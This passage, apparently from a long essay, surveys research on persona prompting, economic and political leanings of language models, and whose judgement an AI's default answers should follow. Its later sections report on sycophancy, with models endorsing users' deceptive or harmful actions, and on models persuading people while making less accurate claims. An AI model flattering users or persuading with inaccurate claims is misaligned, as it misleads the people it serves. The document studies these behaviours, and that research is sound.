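This is partly because the chats often had little to do with the persona. A left-wing persona has little reason to mention politics when asked about its taste in music. A labour economist persona would have much more to say when asked about pointless jobs, so it would probably be more consistent.

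A persona can be a caricature even when the model stays in character. In the results that Reusens and colleagues chose as representative, every occupational persona except the economist came across as extroverted, and economically right-wing personas were less agreeable than left-wing ones. The prompts mentioned neither trait. An economist persona may therefore dismiss workers' feelings because that fits the stereotype, although real economists such as Dur and van Lent have studied those feelings closely.

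Personas also tend to lose the disagreements within a group. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies in which persona prompts captured only a group's average opinion, or outsiders' stereotypes of the group. Suppose 70% of labour economists would say that few jobs are pointless and 30% would say that many are. A persona that always says "few" reports the majority view correctly, but a user will never hear the minority view from it, however often they ask. Javdani and Chang's survey showed that real economists disagree among themselves.

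### Whether more detail helps

A more detailed persona might seem likely to bring back some of this variety. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested the idea on seven chat models with 100 open-ended questions from real users, on topics such as economic systems and religion. Yao put the persona in the system prompt at five levels of detail:

1. no persona, only an instruction to be a helpful assistant
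2. an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher"
3. the occupation with a name, age, race, gender and location
4. about 60 words, adding education, income, marital status, religion and politics
5. a further biography of about 150 words

The four levels with personas described the same 20 people, so only the amount of detail changed. Another model divided each response into separate opinions. Yao then represented the meaning of each opinion numerically and measured the average distance between these representations.

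Giving a persona's occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in diversity on most models. On the model where it helped least often, it still increased diversity on about 81 of the 100 questions. Its gain was about 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative. Adding a name, age and other basic facts reduced diversity on three of the models. The 60-word description changed almost nothing, and the biography brought a modest improvement. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, so a developer can't expect that line in a system prompt to broaden a model's default answers.

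The variety came from using personas with 20 different occupations, and it doesn't mean that any one persona produced a wider range of views. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the types of opinion in each group had no close match in another. Some of this is noise, since two random halves of the responses without personas differed by about 30%. But the result suggests that adding personas broadens the range of opinions more than describing them at greater length.

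People who compared 42 pairs of responses judged the occupation-only version broader 38.1% of the time and the version with basic facts broader 28.6% of the time, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yao also points out that the measure shows the range of opinions, not whether each is as common as in a real population, and that it could reward implausible or off-topic opinions.

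### The same text under another name

Models can also treat an author as a persona and judge a text by whether it suits that author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The descriptions included "a person", "a person from China", the names of other AI models, and no author at all.

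All four models gave statements lower agreement ratings when the prompt said the author was Chinese. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points compared with no author, and about 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. This reason concerns whether the author was typical and has no bearing on whether the statement was right.

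This pattern differs from that of economists, who agreed least with statements that had no named author. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named the model itself as the author than when it named no author, so deference to a trusted source is unlikely to explain their ratings.

Germani and Spitale varied the author's stated nationality but not school of thought, and developers have since replaced the models they used. A more direct test of traditions would ask current models to rate the same claim under different names. One suitable claim is that firms hire lawyers because their rivals do, which Graeber makes and so do Ashenfelter and colleagues. The attribution may also affect the assessment when a user asks an assistant about "this argument by the anarchist David Graeber".

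### When different models give the same view

When no author was named, the four models agreed with one another's statements more than 90% of the time on average, although they came from four competing companies. Ali and colleagues cite research that compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied far less among the models than among the people.

Sourati and colleagues attribute this homogenisation partly to the training objective. A model that learns to predict text favours common continuations over rare ones, and training on human preferences narrows the range further. Ten assistants asked about pointless jobs may all answer from the same tradition, even where ten colleagues might draw on several.

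The narrowing could also reinforce itself. People increasingly write with assistants, and later models may learn from what they publish. Sourati and colleagues report that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has already become less varied in style. This is weaker evidence that opinions have become less varied, because two people can use the same phrases to defend opposite views.

### Polling many personas

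A developer could respond by putting a question to many personas and combining their answers. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for diverse teams of AI agents, which they say search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. In one of their examples, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers. Research on the idea almost stopped, but a few dissenters continued and turned out to be right.

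There is some evidence that a single model can benefit from taking on several roles. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a base model only for correct answers, it began to question itself and shift perspective without being trained to. Using personas might likewise help a model raise an argument that its default answer leaves out, such as the possibility that two opposing lawyers cancel each other out.

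These benefits are clearest for problems where somebody can eventually recognise the right answer, such as whether bacteria cause ulcers or whether competition eliminates idle staff. A team of personas could help with the second question, which is part of the dispute about jobs, but it has no comparable way to discover whether a job that suits only the employer should count as useful.

Polling also requires someone to choose the weights, and that choice can change the answer without any new information about jobs. If a developer puts the question to each of the four traditions in the table equally often, the chance of "yes" is (0.20 + 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 4, or 0.61, compared with model A's default of 0.49. If the developer lists labour economics as two schools with the same views, the figure falls to 0.53.

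The personas also all depend on what one model has learned about the traditions. Suppose real labour economists would say "yes" 35% of the time, but the model's labour economist says it 20% of the time. Polling that persona a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the 20% but get no closer to 35%. Adding models from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training collections didn't overlap, but the political positions in those collections were still very similar.

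Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems are less diverse than they want. Letting the personas talk to one another may even reduce diversity. In Yao's experiment, giving models full biographies increased the number of distinct types of opinion by 82% when the model interviewed each persona separately over three rounds, but by only 15% when the personas held a group discussion.

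Polling personas is therefore a reasonable way to collect arguments, but it gives a poor estimate of how many economists or sociologists accept them. People outside the model have to check whether a persona represents its tradition. A developer could compare the persona's reasons with those in the tradition's published work, or mix its answers with those of real labour economists and ask other economists to pick out the imitations.

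## Which way models lean on economic questions

To check how well models imitate economists, Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models from five developers 885 statements that leading academic economists had already voted on. The statements came from the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, which has recorded economists' votes since 2011 on matters such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Gürdal and Torul compared the models' answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give its reasons in a sentence or two, and rate its own confidence.

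The models chose the panel's most common answer on 45% (Grok 4.1) to 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the statements. Only 0.1% of their answers were "strongly agree", compared with 13.1% of the economists'. But they chose "strongly disagree" about as often as the economists did.

The models matched the panel less well where the economists disagreed with one another, partly because the scoring treats the most common answer as correct even if only 40% of the economists gave it. Every model also did worse, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, on statements about what ought to happen than on statements about what does happen. Gürdal and Torul separated the two kinds by searching for keywords, so their method would probably count a mixed claim such as "many jobs are pointless" as factual.

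A pair of models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for a pair of economists. On the statements that divided the panel most, pairs of models were about twice as likely to agree as pairs of economists.

### Agreement with market-oriented economists

Economists sometimes call colleagues "freshwater" if they tend to trust markets and "saltwater" if they are more willing to support government intervention. The names come from the lakes and coasts near the universities associated with each view. Gürdal and Torul classified panel members at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They calculated how often each model agreed with each group on the same statements.

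Gürdal and Torul found that 10 of the 15 models agreed more with freshwater economists than with saltwater economists. They report a "freshwater bias" in 13 of the models, but that figure compares freshwater economists with panel members outside both groups, such as those at Yale or Princeton. Most of the leading models also agreed more with saltwater economists than with these other members.

The differences are small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than with the outsiders, and with saltwater economists 1.9 points more often. The gap between those two figures was the widest among the five leading models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 1.6 and 1.3, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

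The models' written reasons seemed to lean the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, and picked out 346 statements on which the two imitations clearly disagreed. On these statements, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons that were closer to the imitation Acemoglu's position.

This evidence is weaker than the votes. Model-written imitations of economists can be caricatures, and the method for scoring the reasons appears to be noisy. Gürdal and Torul scored each reason by its similarity to five sample justifications that Claude had also written, one for each possible answer. The scores matched the panel's most common answer on only 28 to 38% of the statements and spread the models' reasons fairly evenly over the five answers. Gürdal and Torul interpret this spread as a sign of strong conviction that post-training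 keeps out of the models' votes, but a method that couldn't tell the five answers apart would produce much the same spread.

### Accuracy on published findings

Researchers can also compare models with the results of economic studies rather than with economists' opinions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts with 10,490 findings about cause and effect from leading economics and finance journals. Four language models, which were not shown the results, judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed in 1,056 cases. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, whereas a supporter of intervention would not. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of these judgements, and each accepted more than 90%.

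Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the result of each study from a description of its setting. In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched what one side expected. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3% of the results that supporters of intervention expected and 59.8% of those that supporters of markets expected. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the intervention side. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did very slightly better on the market side. The average gap was 20.2 percentage points on health care but only 1.0 on trade.

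The gap remained when Lee and colleagues reworded the prompt in five ways and when they compared only cases of similar difficulty. But a model could show the same gap without favouring intervention. Of the 878 published results, 57.7% suited the interventionist side. A model might identify the right answer in a third of the cases and guess in the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because it has learned that such results are more common. It would then be right in 72% of the interventionist cases and 62% of the market ones, close to the averages for the real models. Comparing cases of similar difficulty wouldn't remove the gap, because the model would still guess in the same proportions.

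The direction of a model's mistakes is a better test. The imaginary model would wrongly give the interventionist answer about 143 times and the market answer just as often. The real models' mistakes leaned slightly towards intervention. Among closed models, which companies offer without releasing their parameters, interventionist mistakes outnumbered market ones by 2.3% of all mistakes on average, compared with 7.3% among openly available models. Most of the models therefore seem to lean towards interventionist answers more than the published results justify, but the lean in closed models is much smaller than the gap in accuracy suggests.

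### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Gürdal and Torul's main result suggests that models lean towards the market, and Lee and colleagues' suggests that they lean towards intervention. Both can be right because they compare the models with different things. Suppose a model gives the market-oriented answer to 50 questions out of 100. It leans towards the market compared with a panel of economists that gives that answer to 40, and towards intervention compared with published research that supports that answer on 60. The two studies use more complicated measures and different questions, but their results also depend on what they treat as the neutral point.

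Both benchmarks depend on choices that other researchers could have made differently. The panel results reflect which economists were invited, and most of the statements went to the American members. All 15 models agreed more often with the American economists than with the European ones, so a panel with more Europeans would have made the models look less expert. Gürdal and Torul classified economists by university, although economists in the same department can disagree.

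Which findings get published depends on what researchers choose to study and what journals accept. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could skew their benchmark even if every study is sound. If journals prefer to publish evidence that a policy works, for instance, a model that predicts published results accurately will overestimate how often policies work.

The two studies agree more closely on how models compare with one another. The table shows three models tested in both, although Lee and colleagues used a faster version of Grok 4.1. Higher numbers mean a stronger lean towards market-oriented economists in the middle column and a larger advantage on interventionist findings in the last column.

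| Model | Extra agreement with freshwater over saltwater economists (percentage points) | Extra accuracy when the published result suited intervention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | 10.2 |

Claude is the most market-oriented of the three models on both measures, and GPT-5.2 is the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the differences in the middle column are small. But we would expect this matching order if both studies had detected the same differences between the models and disagreed only about where the neutral point lies, since comparing models doesn't require a neutral point.

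### Weighing outcomes without a benchmark

A test can also measure what makes a model change its answer, which requires no benchmark. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once to estimate how much each one matters. The model played a minister or a central bank governor and scored a policy from 0 to 100 after reading a forecast of seven outcomes. Each outcome was either high or low, which gave 128 combinations for each of five policies, or 640 scenarios. GPT-4o mini scored every scenario 100 times.

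Higher unemployment lowered the score by 15.9 points on average, more environmental harm by 14.5 and higher inequality by 14.3. Higher public debt lowered it by 9.0 and higher inflation by 7.1. When the model played a central bank governor, the effect of inflation rose to 12.9 points, still less than the 17.5 points for unemployment. Chupilkin also gave four other models the fiscal stimulus scenarios, and unemployment had the largest effect on their scores too.

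The sizes of these effects depend on the forecasts. High inflation meant 5% instead of about 2%, and high inequality meant that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose by two points instead of falling by two. There is no agreed way to say how much inflation is as bad as a given rise in the Gini coefficient. If the forecast had put inflation at 15%, inflation might have had the largest effect on the model.

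Such a ranking can be unstable. In the original version of the study, from July 2025, growth mattered least, raising the score by only 2.9 points. In a revision five months later, Chupilkin lists high growth among the outcomes that most models strongly prefer. Inflation and debt rank lower in both versions, so the finding about them looks more reliable.

An experiment like this can show which outcomes affect a model's verdict, whether its priorities change with the policy, and how models differ. To conclude that a model leans left, someone must also decide how much a neutral minister would care about unemployment. Chupilkin describes the models as left of centre using the traditional concerns of macroeconomics as the benchmark. The original study did not give the scenarios to human ministers, economists or voters, who might also have put unemployment first.

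### Economists' verdicts on ChatGPT's advice

For *Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT*, Iazdi (2023) asked ChatGPT in April 2023 what it would do about Brazil's interest rates, taxes and inequality. Then 83 Brazilian economists, all university teachers or postgraduate students, rated its answers from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox) without knowing who had written them. Orthodox economics is roughly the dominant, neoclassical school, and heterodox economics covers schools that reject it, such as Marxist and feminist economics.

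Iazdi also had the models rate the views of two Brazilian ministers, again without names, to check that they understood the scale in similar ways. On average, they gave 1.2 to Paulo Guedes, a former economy minister, and 6.4 to Fernando Haddad, then the finance minister.

The economists' ratings of ChatGPT's advice showed no consistent lean. But the more heterodox economists considered themselves, the more heterodox they tended to find the advice. Iazdi treats this as an indication, not a firm result. If it is right, the average rating depends partly on who answers the questionnaire. Most of these economists put themselves toward the heterodox end of the scale, at 8 or higher, so a more orthodox group would probably have rated the same advice as more orthodox.

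The advice also gave them little to disagree about. On interest rates and income tax, ChatGPT mostly listed considerations without recommending a policy. Only its answer on inequality made definite proposals, including higher taxes on large incomes and support for small businesses. A model can therefore appear impartial because it hasn't recommended anything.

### Hedged and forced answers

Models given the same prompt differ in how often they decline to take a side. Gürdal and Torul let the models answer "uncertain", as the panel of economists did in 21% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for about a third of the statements and Grok 4.1 for fewer than 1%. Grok matched the panel least often of all 15 models, though it reported an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10.

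Adding one sentence to a prompt can turn a hedged answer into a definite one. In an informal test in May 2026, a user asked ten configurations of seven models which jobs are morally best, and they typically gave no concrete advice. When the user added that people disagree but that the model should pick an answer using its best judgement, all ten recommended particular kinds of work. Seven based their recommendations on the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. The other three drew on some of its ideas or organisations.

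Seven configurations also suggested taking a well-paid job to give the money away. By that standard, a hedge-fund manager whose trading adds nothing could still have a worthwhile job if she gave enough of her salary to charity. None of the four definitions of a bullshit job compared earlier depends on what workers do with their pay.

When the user asked the models where they would give money, without further prompting, nine of the ten configurations put global health charities first or second, and five explicitly or implicitly adopted effective altruism's principles.

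These results are suggestive at best. Only the user scored the answers, and the models may have had access to the user's location in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the effective altruism movement is strong. Another person repeated the question about money without any personal settings and got similar answers. But the link to effective altruism was weaker when someone outside the movement chose the wording and used the free versions of three chatbots. In another trial, Gemini's answer contained no effective altruist ideas when a question about how to help was written as if by a parent who had just taken a child to hospital.

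The Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots on political questions more generally (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten News' summary of the test, also titled *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which have a reputation as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not.

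Presenting two sides in 30 words is hard, but Gemini's results show that it is possible. The test therefore measures which arguments a model keeps when space is short. GPT-5.5 might well include more right-leaning arguments in the longer answers that users usually get when they set no limit. The percentages also depend on how the newspaper classified arguments as left or right, which is another choice of benchmark.

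### What the studies leave untested

Most of these experiments prompted models to answer from a particular viewpoint, so they did not measure the models' default answers. Gürdal and Torul told models to answer as expert academic economists, Lee and colleagues' main prompt asked for an expert economist, and Chupilkin had models answer as ministers or central bankers. A user who asks an assistant about pointless jobs without assigning it a role may get an answer from a different tradition.

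Scores and multiple-choice answers also leave out the conditions and exceptions that a model can include in a normal reply. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt, so they could not test whether different wording would have changed the votes. Lee and colleagues did vary the wording, which makes their result more robust to differences in phrasing.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Developers have replaced the version of ChatGPT that Iazdi tested and the models in Chupilkin's original study, and have released successors to the newest models in the other two studies. Lee and colleagues found that the most recent models in their sample had moved towards the market side, so their average across 20 older and newer models is a poor guide to any current model.

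None of the four economics studies tested models on whether pointless jobs exist, or on whether an economist's account of work is preferable to an anthropologist's. Their results don't answer these questions by analogy either. Freshwater and saltwater economists disagree about how well markets work, but both groups belong to the mainstream of one discipline, and a model's answers could match either group's views without including Graeber's explanation. Graeber doesn't fit the interventionist side either, because he thought politicians who promise more jobs help to keep pointless ones going. Iazdi's heterodox category is closer, since it includes Marxists, but the advice those economists rated was about interest rates, taxes and inequality.

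The question about morally good careers is closest to the dispute over jobs. In most answers, the models judged work by how much good it does for the world, which is closer to Graeber's standard than to an employer's willingness to pay. But the word "morally" in the question encourages that standard. To find out what models say about pointless jobs by default, researchers would have to ask about them many times in neutral words, without assigning the model a role or limiting the length of its answers. They would also need economists, sociologists and anthropologists to identify the tradition behind each answer's reasons.

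## Whose judgement the default could follow

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found that a model usually answers the question about jobs as a labour economist would. Its developer would still have to decide whether to keep that default or train the model to follow somebody else's judgement. The default could follow the judgement of relevant experts, the general public, the workers whose jobs people are arguing about, the individual user or the developer, or it could follow the model's own assessment of the evidence.

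### Relevant experts

The case for following experts is simple:

1. Someone who has studied a question carefully is more likely to answer it correctly than someone who hasn't.
2. A model should give the answer that is most likely to be correct.
3. A model should therefore give the experts' answer.

Deferring to experts works well for questions about a drug's side effects, where nearly everyone agrees which experts to ask. But economists, sociologists and anthropologists all study work, and the argument for deferring to experts doesn't establish which of them are the experts on pointless jobs.

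A developer who chose whom to follow by academic standing would choose economists. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) places them at the top of an implicit pecking order among the American social sciences, with higher pay and unusual confidence in their own discipline. Economists also cite other disciplines less than those disciplines cite them. Between 2000 and 2009, 0.3% of the references in the American Economic Review went to leading sociology journals, while 2.3% of those in the American Sociological Review went to leading economics journals. In a 2006 survey, 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25% of sociologists, although fewer than half of the 100 economists sampled replied.

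If economists seldom read sociologists or anthropologists, their confidence is weak evidence that those disciplines have nothing to add, though economists may still be right about jobs.

Economists also agree with one another more than most social scientists do. Fourcade and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Economists may have reached more consensus, or their leading departments and journals may have more control over what counts as good research. Agreement among economists is much better evidence for a view if they reached it independently than if they learned it from the same textbooks.

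Philosophers have studied how people should respond when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as reliable as they are. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident in their answers, since neither has independent reason to think the other made the mistake.

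Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a more general rule. Someone who disagrees with an adviser should ask what chance they would have given themselves, beforehand, of being the one who was right in such a disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about work correctly and an anthropologist 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. The economist alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of the questions, and the anthropologist alone on 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. When they disagree, the economist is right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time. A model given these figures should favour the economist's answer but still give the anthropologist's some weight.

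Nobody has such figures for pointless jobs, and each side would dispute how to score the other. Elga gives a similar example of two people who disagree about abortion and don't regard each other as peers, because each thinks the other is also wrong about many related moral questions. Graeber and a market economist likewise disagree about whether prices measure usefulness and how far to trust workers' accounts. On Christensen's view, neither could dismiss the other for reaching the wrong conclusion about jobs, because a judgement of someone's reliability has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute.

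A developer can avoid some of this by choosing different experts for each part of the question. Labour economists have the best methods for testing whether competition eliminates idle staff, while anthropologists and sociologists of organisations are better at finding out what people in an office do all day. A model that followed each group on its own subject might answer that competitive firms probably keep few workers who bring in nothing, but that some profitable work, such as that of opposing lawyers, may add little in total.

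That still leaves open what should count as pointless. Fourcade and colleagues note that economists usually take people's preferences as fixed, so economic training doesn't equip them to judge which preferences are worth satisfying. Moral philosophers study that question but disagree about it, so a model can use their arguments but has no shared verdict to follow. Models also seem worse at following experts when the experts are divided, as Gürdal and Torul found with their panel of economists.

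### The general public

A default answer can reach hundreds of millions of people, and no profession has special authority over their values. Supporters of democracy believe that people who share a rule should have a say in making it. If a default is such a rule, the public should help choose it.

Two AI companies have tried versions of this. In 2023, for the *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think, to vote on existing rules or propose new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, but most statements had broad support.

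Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. These shared roughly half of their concepts and values with the 58 principles that Anthropic had written for Claude, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The exercise seems to have had only a small effect on Claude. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 mentions one principle added from this research, on respect for disability rights.

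OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which over 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts instead of voting on rules. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec in response. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

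Both exercises were about how a chatbot should behave in general, and people can support a general rule while disagreeing about what it requires. One of the 75 principles favours balanced information that reflects all sides, which would support a reply that sets out several views of pointless jobs. Another favours the answer that keeps most closely to facts rather than opinion, which is little help with a claim that mixes the two, such as "bullshit jobs exist".

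The public can also be wrong about facts. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested 2,414 Americans on six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's, and found that 93% held at least one. A model that followed majority opinion on such matters would repeat common mistakes to people who had asked in order to learn.

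Supporters of public input can reply that people should hear the evidence before they vote. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses data from four such polls in the United States. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

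A developer could learn from a deliberative poll on work which definition of a pointless job an informed public prefers, but nobody appears to have held one. Even if a clear majority preferred to judge jobs by social loss, for example, that would not show that a user who prefers the worker's verdict is mistaken. The majority's preference would matter more if a government had to choose one definition for official statistics, because everybody would then have to share it.

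### The workers themselves

Workers know things about their jobs that nobody else does. In their daily work, they may notice that a manager never opens their reports or that two departments check the same form. Outsiders who study profits or job titles will miss this, and managers may have reasons to overlook it, since their own standing can depend on the size of their staff. On this view, a model's default answer about whether a job is pointless should follow the judgement of the person who does it.

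There is also a moral reason. Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that a hearer wrongs a speaker by giving them too little credibility out of prejudice, which she calls testimonial injustice. One of her examples is the jury in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves a black defendant because he is black. A manager who ignores a cleaner's account of the building because she is a cleaner may commit the same wrong. A model could routinely do something similar. The models Germani and Spitale tested gave lower scores to identical statements when the prompt said the author was Chinese.

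But Fricker allows hearers to doubt what they are told. She objects to giving speakers less credibility than they deserve, and she doesn't count an innocent error about someone's reliability as an injustice. An economist who doubts the fund accountant Bruce because he sees only a small part of the bank's work has given a reason unrelated to prejudice, and would presumably doubt a senior banker who saw just as little.

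How much credibility workers deserve depends on what they are talking about. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing people have on their own thoughts and feelings. If a refuse collector says that his job feels pointless, that normally settles how it feels to him, but not what would happen to the city's health if nobody collected the refuse. If two telemarketers make the same calls with the same results but disagree about whether the calls help anybody, either at least one of them is wrong about the effects or they are using different standards. Both may still be right about how the work feels.

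Workers can misjudge their contribution, as the research on alienation suggests, and they may also have a stake in the answer. A hedge-fund manager who has spent twenty years in the business has a strong motive to think it worthwhile.

Defenders of workers can accept all this and still argue that a model should treat what workers say about their daily tasks as good evidence unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a worker not knowing where the work goes next. This seems right, because nobody could have learned from a bank's financial accounts that Irene's colleagues spent hours arguing over typing errors.

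In all of the large surveys, only a minority of workers call their jobs useless, so if the default followed workers' judgement, the model's answer would be that some jobs are bullshit but most are not. This would leave out everyone else a job affects, such as the people a telemarketer calls during dinner.

### The individual user

Users have a good claim to decide the evaluative part of an answer. They are adults, and they will bear the consequences of any decision they base on the answer. An adviser normally helps people pursue their own aims, within limits, and doesn't replace those aims. A model should therefore answer by the user's standards.

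The model would answer that very few bullshit jobs exist if the user cares only whether a job gives people what they are willing to pay for, and that probably quite a few exist if the user thinks work must benefit society as a whole. These answers do not conflict, as long as each user knows which standard the model has applied.

However, a user who gets the default hasn't asked for a viewpoint, so the model has to infer one from clues such as an occupation or a remark about politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested how six AI systems respond to such clues. In 7,500 scripted conversations, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question, and twice pressed for a direct answer.

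The systems differed most on contested topics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take one with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of who asked. Developers can therefore make a model adapt on some subjects and stay firm on others.

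A model that adapts too readily to its users will flatter them. Timoneda explains that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on those ratings learn to agree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

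Users don't reliably protect themselves against this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that people consistently trust and prefer flattering chatbots, and give higher ratings to conversations that could push them towards false beliefs or towards actions that conflict with their values. For example, a worker who suspects that her job is pointless may be delighted when a model agrees, and resign even though her work helps many people.

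Adapting answers to users' views could also divide users. If Graeber's admirers always hear that bullshit jobs are common and investors always hear that they are rare, the two groups will have even less information in common when they argue about such jobs.

Defenders of the user's claim can reply that respecting people's values doesn't require agreeing with their beliefs. A model can apply a user's standard of usefulness and still report facts that the user won't like, and it can ask about that standard instead of inferring it from a profession or party. Users may also mind unwelcome facts less than developers fear. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval, on average, compared with answers that took the participant's side.

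This reply answers most of the objection for users who have explained what they value, but it provides no default for someone who types only "Do bullshit jobs exist?"

### The developer

The developer's claim is practical:

1. Training will make some answers more likely than others, whatever the developer does.
2. The developer controls the training and can correct its mistakes.
3. Customers, courts and governments hold the developer responsible for its product.
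4. Whoever is responsible for a decision should be the one who makes it.

The first three premises are fairly secure. The fourth is doubtful when a decision affects people who never agreed to it. A newspaper owner is responsible for the newspaper, but readers may still object if the owner uses it to change their politics without telling them. This matters more for developers the more conversations with models change what people think.

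Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use. They had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy proposals with one of six models, which were not told to persuade anyone, or chat about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 10. That figure counts movement in both directions, and some of the movement would probably have occurred if people had just answered the same questions twice.

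Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the earlier deliberative polls, which is reassuring if deliberation improves people's opinions. But unlike the polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a model could produce similar shifts by a very different process.

Models have larger effects when someone sets them up to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for assigned positions with 76,977 adults in Britain. Models prompted only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and models prompted to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The methods that made models more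 persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, which is more than the gain the study predicts from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. A developer's post-training choices can therefore affect persuasion more than the model's size does, even if the developer wasn't trying to make the model persuasive.

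Models can now also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 elite debaters, who had chosen and researched the topics, moved opinions by 8.3 points in written conversations. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further, largely because of how much information they supplied. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching.

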